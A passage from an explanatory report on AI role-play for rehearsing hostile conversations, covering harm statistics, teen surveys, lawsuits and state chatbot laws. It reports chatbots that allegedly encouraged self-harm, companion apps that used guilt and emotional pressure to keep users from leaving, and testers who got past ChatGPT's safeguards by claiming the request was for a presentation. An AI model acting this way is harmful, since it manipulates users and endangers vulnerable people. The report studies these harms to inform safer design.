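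| People studied, with no serious event | Highest plausible rate of serious harm |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 86 | 3.5%, or 1 in 29 |
| 300 | 1% |
| 968 | 0.3%, or 1 in 323 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |

Lin and colleagues recorded no adverse events among 86 people who practised difficult conversations. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a study of that size would still have a 92% chance of recording none. At that rate, an app with a million users would harm about a thousand of them.

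The rule also assumes that researchers followed everyone and would have noticed any harm. If ten people stopped replying, researchers can't count them as unharmed. Participants must also resemble later users, which is unlikely when a trial excludes people with suicidal thoughts but anyone can use the finished app.

The evidence is weaker for vulnerable groups. If nine of the 86 participants had PTSD and none of them were harmed, the true rate of harm for people with PTSD could still be as high as about 28%. (The rule of three gives 33%, but it is less accurate for very small samples.) A study of thousands of healthy volunteers would not improve this estimate.

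Serious events also happen to people who never practise, so a trial needs a control group to show how many the practice caused. Researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rate of these events from 1% to 2%. Most developers won't run a trial that large before release, but they could start with supervised users, ask about harm at fixed intervals and publish the results, including how many people they lost contact with.

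### Less visible harms

Some of the most likely harms would not show up in hospital admissions. Overconfidence is the best documented of these. Novice counsellors who practised with AI patients went from underrating their skills to overrating them, and something similar may happen in shooter drills. Pupils and staff in New York schools became more likely to agree that they knew what to do, but after four years of drills in one district, about a fifth of classrooms still failed to complete all four steps of a lockdown. A nurse who overrates her ability to calm people may stay with a violent father when she should leave, so the exercise should include some scenes in which no reply works.

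Practice might also teach aggression. A user who learns that a simulated bully backs down when threatened may try threats on a colleague. In the Rehearsal experiment, people who practised with AI characters made fewer threats than the control group, but that program taught cooperation and gave feedback on every message. An app that invited users to vent their anger could have the opposite effect. Bushman (2002) provoked 600 students and had some of them hit a punching bag while thinking about the person who had angered them. Those who hit the bag were angrier and more aggressive afterwards than students who sat quietly.

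Bushman's experiment also gives reason to worry about rumination, which means going over a grievance again and again. The nurse could recreate a particular father's insults every night and consider it practice. Rehearsal should lead her to a reply she can use, and then she can move on to a different relative. If she keeps returning to the same scene without trying anything new, she may be making her anger or fear worse. An app could detect the repetition and suggest a break, though nobody has tested whether that would help.

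Self-blame may be the hardest of these harms to detect, because it would appear only after a real incident. If a father hits the nurse a month after her training, she and her manager may both think she could have stopped him by choosing better words. An AI exercise could tell users, before practice and again in the review, that only the attacker is responsible, as facilitators in the Canadian programme did. A trial should then ask trained nurses who later face abuse whom they hold responsible, and compare their answers with those of untrained nurses after similar incidents.

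## Hostile role-play in consumer products and the rules that apply

People can argue with a cruel AI character without going through a hospital or an educator. Companion apps such as Character.AI let users create characters and talk to them, and the ChatGPT exercise for nurses works in an ordinary chat window. Evidence about these conversations comes mainly from surveys of teenagers, tests by people posing as users, and court complaints.

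### How often users meet hostile characters

No survey seems to have asked how many people seek out a bullying character, or whether they do so for practice. The closest is an anonymous online survey of 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 by Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, published in the Journal of Adolescence as *Risks and Harms of Conversational Artificial Intelligence (CAI) Chatbot Use Among US Youth*. They asked teenagers how often and why they used chatbots, and whether they had had any of 13 kinds of bad experience. Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* describes the survey. The table gives the results from the paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Why Young Teens Are Vulnerable to Conversational AI*.

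| Experience with a chatbot | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| It asked for personal information that made them uncomfortable | 32.3% |
| They felt manipulated or pressured | 23.1% |
| It encouraged them to act unethically or illegally | 18.7% |
| It gave false information | 17.1% |
| It prompted them to do something risky | 15.2% |
| Messages about self-harm | 14.7% |
| Messages about suicide | 13.0% |
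| At least one of the 13 | 47.1% |

The abstract doesn't mention insults. The answer closest to having met a controlling character is feeling manipulated or pressured, but a teenager might also give that answer about a chatbot that begged them to stay.

The figures are also hard to interpret. In one place the university applies the 47.1% to all the teenagers surveyed, and in another to chatbot users. Since 60.2% had ever used a chatbot, the first reading means about 78% of users had a bad experience, and the second means about 28% of all the teenagers did. The university also says that chatbots encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, whereas the abstract reports exposure to messages about them, which might include being given a suicide hotline number.

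Other surveys give different estimates of use. Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns* reports that 64% of teenagers in a Pew survey had used an AI chatbot. In a Common Sense Media survey described by the Child Mind Institute, 72% had used an AI companion. Companions are only one kind of chatbot, so their higher figure must come from differences in the surveys' definitions or samples.

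Teenagers say they use chatbots mostly for fun. In Hinduja and Patchin's survey, 85% of users gave entertainment as a reason, 65.6% advice and 49.2% emotional support. In the Common Sense survey, 17% gave as a reason that companions were always available, and 14% that companions did not judge them. Both reasons would also appeal to someone rehearsing a hard conversation.

RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, about 19% of whom had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those, 91.7% found the advice at least somewhat helpful, according to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2026). They were rating advice, so the figure doesn't show whether being insulted by a chatbot helps. In the experiments with language models, people's opinions of their own progress were also a poor guide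 to their skill.

Automatic records of use avoid some of the problems with memory and wording. Maheux et al. (2026) conclude from such records that young people's conversations with AI may involve romance, sex and violence, especially among younger users. But someone reading a violent scene in a log can't tell whether the user who wrote it was rehearsing, playing or in distress.

### Incidents and lawsuits

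Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026 and filed an unredacted complaint in October. According to *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026), the complaint describes a chatbot that called a user who felt bad about their appearance "ugly as hell" and advised them to starve themselves. Another allegedly encouraged someone who was thinking about self-harm. In March 2025, a user told the company's help centre that a chatbot had become aggressive, mocked them as mentally ill and told them to kill themselves.

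Horwitz notes that the circumstances of these chats are unclear, and they matter a great deal for hostile practice. The user may have asked for a cruel character, another user may have written it that way, or a friendly character may have turned on someone who expected comfort. In the first case the user at least chose the hostility, though a safe product would still have stopped before encouraging self-harm. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce the behaviour, but Character.AI had added safety measures since the alleged chats, so this is weak evidence about whether they took place.

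Tests by people posing as users are easier to check, because the testers know what they typed. *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis* (Vilcarino, 2025) describes how a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, posed as three 13-year-olds in messages to ChatGPT. The group rated 638 of 1,200 replies as harmful. When ChatGPT resisted, the testers often got past its safeguards by saying the information was for a presentation. "It's only for practice" is a similar excuse, and a hostile practice tool has to accept it for insults but not for everything else. The test used a 2025 version of ChatGPT, so current models may behave differently.

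The courts have established very little. As of 25 October 2026, no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a summary of court records published by an app company. In the best-known case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go forward without deciding whether they were true. The parties then settled, and the case ended in October 2026 without a trial.

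The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as the alleged lack of age checks and reporting tools, but not for claims about the ideas a character expressed. On that reasoning, a missing stop button in a practice tool would more likely count as a defect than an insult from its character would. This was an early ruling by a single trial judge, so other courts may disagree.

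Moen counts at least seven states that sued OpenAI between June and October 2026, and Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three further suits against the company. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October. The company says in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it will close the platform if no suitable buyer comes forward, and *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) reports that the court approved the bidding rules in November. Anyone who rehearses with an app has reason to ask what will happen to the transcripts if the app changes owners.

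### Why these data cannot show cause

Users choose their own characters, and people in distress may choose differently from others. Suppose an app has 10,000 users, 1,000 of them severely distressed. If 30% of the distressed users and 5% of the others seek out a hostile character, 750 people will talk to one, and 300 of them (40%) will be severely distressed, compared with about 8% of everyone else. In a survey, severe distress would be about five times as common among users of hostile characters, even if the characters had no effect on anyone.

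A survey could also make a harmful product look safe if the people who enjoy arguing with a bully character are mostly confident. Surveying the same people repeatedly would help show whether distress came before or after the conversations. Even then, something else, such as bullying at school, could have caused both the distress and the interest in hostile characters.

Lawsuits are also biased because they begin with harm. A nurse who handles an angry father well after practising with a chatbot has no reason to tell an attorney general. Complaints can show that a product is capable of producing a dangerous reply, which is enough reason to fix it. But they don't record how many people had similar conversations and came to no harm, so they can't establish how often such replies injure people.

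### Apps that resist a goodbye

Experiments provide much better evidence about how companion apps treat users who try to leave. Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) describes work in which Julian De Freitas and colleagues had a language model pose as a user of six apps. The model said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers recorded the app's reply. They did this 200 times with each app.

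| App | Replies that used emotional pressure |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

When users said goodbye, some replies made them feel guilty, some hinted at a secret, and some ignored the goodbye. Flourish, a wellness app, never used this kind of pressure, so developers can evidently avoid it.

The researchers then tested whether the pressure keeps people talking. They had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye, and randomly varied how it replied to the goodbye. Participants could leave at once by pressing a prominent button. The table shows the average time they stayed after saying goodbye and the average number of further messages they sent.

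| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 16 | 0.2 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 |
| "No, you're not going", while grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 55 | 1.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 |

Every kind of pressure kept people longer than the polite farewell did. An extra minute is not much, but these people had only just met the chatbot and had no attachment to it. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hinted secret, and anger led people to send more messages after every kind of pressure. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Some were polite even to the character that grabbed their arm. Among 250 people who wrote back, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

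The simulated mother poses a special problem because a real one might well shout "Don't you walk away from me!", so a realistic character does much the same thing as a manipulative app. The nurse may also want to practise ending a conversation with someone who objects. The software can allow this if it separates leaving the scene from leaving the exercise. The mother can protest when the nurse says she has to go, but should say nothing more once the nurse presses the stop button.

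Developers of practice apps also need to be careful about treating longer use as success. Companion apps may benefit when people stay longer, but a nurse who sends six more messages after trying to leave a practice session may be angry or too polite to stop. A practice app should treat those messages as a warning sign.

### What developers allow

The main developers permit insults in some circumstances. A 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, barred unprompted abuse but allowed insults on request, as when a user types "Roast me". Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude allows businesses to give the model a persona. Under the constitution, Claude should break character if the role-play seems to be harming the user, and should refer people to emergency services when a life is at risk. OpenAI told Vilcarino that it trains ChatGPT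 to direct people who express harmful thoughts to a professional or a loved one, and that ChatGPT provides links to crisis lines.

These policies allow the simulated mother, but they are general principles and do not specify how harsh she may become or how long the abuse may last. A model may also fail to follow them, just as models in the RoleFUZZER tests often broke character or overrode players' safety signals. A hospital that runs an open model on its own server also has to add its own safeguards.

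### State laws on companion chatbots

American state legislatures considered about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), whose main duties began in January 2026, applies to "companion chatbots". It defines these as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several interactions.

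This definition may exclude some practice tools. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, it doesn't cover chatbots that don't sustain a relationship. The law might therefore not apply to an exercise that simulates a new angry mother each time and retains nothing about the nurse. It would be more likely to cover an app with a recurring bully who remembers the user. SB 243 also exempts bots that a business uses only for its own operations, and a hospital might argue that staff training qualifies.

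Operators covered by SB 243 must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. They must also have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. So a simulated bully should never tell a user to die, even though some real bullies do. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many referrals they made, and must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. The law firm ZwillGen doubts that searching for keywords will be enough. Role-play makes suicidal thoughts harder to detect, because the software has to distinguish what a user says in character from what they mean. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

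SB 243 as passed requires operators to remind users they know to be under 18, at least every three hours, to take a break. Three hours is nine times as long as a session in the nurse's plan, and a sustained attack could do a lot of harm in that time.

California has since strengthened these rules. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, which the California State Senate calls Adam's Law after a teenager who died in 2025. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that the law limits how long minors may use chatbots and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) adds that operators must assess the likelihood of harm to users and undergo independent audits. The California State Assembly describes a separate bill that proposed something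 closer to the automatic stop in the nurse's plan. After a credible sign of crisis, the chatbot would have to stay silent until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation.

Other states have similar rules. New York requires a crisis protocol and a reminder every three hours that the companion is not human, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* puts New York's maximum penalty at $15,000 a day. Connecticut's law, which took effect in October 2026, requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and signs of self-harm, according to Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations*. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) also lists new laws in Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington.

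### When practice counts as therapy or a medical device

TechCrunch's *California becomes first state to regulate AI companion chatbots* reports that Illinois, Nevada and Utah restrict or ban chatbots as a substitute for licensed mental health care. Much the same conversation would look like training in an app that helps nurses phrase their answers to angry relatives, but like treatment in one that offers exposure therapy for PTSD.

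Under US law too, a product can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease or other condition. A developer who advertises "practise difficult conversations" is therefore much less likely to need approval than one who advertises relief from social anxiety disorder. The Food and Drug Administration generally doesn't regulate low-risk products that only promote general wellness, such as apps for managing everyday stress, but an app designed to provoke fear might not count as low-risk.

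This gives developers a reason to make modest claims, but people with PTSD can still download an app whose description doesn't mention PTSD. They may practise without the screening and supervision a treatment trial would provide. A disclaimer that the app is not therapy may help the developer more than it helps these users.

### How the rules compare with what hostile practice needs

SB 243 was written for chatbots that form relationships with users, so it covers only part of the nurse's session plan.

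| Element of the plan | Requirement in SB 243 as passed |
|---|---|
| She knows that the mother is software | A notice if users could be misled, and always for known minors |
| The program responds to signs of suicidal thoughts | A protocol and referral to a crisis service |
| Sessions last about 20 minutes | A break reminder every three hours, for known minors only |
| A stop button ends the hostility at once | None |
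| Someone asks about recent assaults and trauma symptoms | None |
| Hostility rises gradually | None |
| Someone checks on her after a week and a month | None |

The required reports would not show whether hostile practice was harming people either. Crisis referrals could rise because more users were in danger or because the software had become better at recognising danger, and the count would not include a nurse who quietly began avoiding the unit's entrance.

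The rules also differ from the plan on whom to alert. SB 1119 has operators contact a minor's parents, whereas the plan has the program alert an educator at the hospital if the nurse mentions harming herself. An educator can respond faster than a hotline shown on a screen, but also works for her employer. If she thinks an honest answer could affect her job, she may hide her distress, and the program would miss it. The hospital should choose someone with no say over her shifts or promotion to receive alerts, and tell her who it is before the first session.
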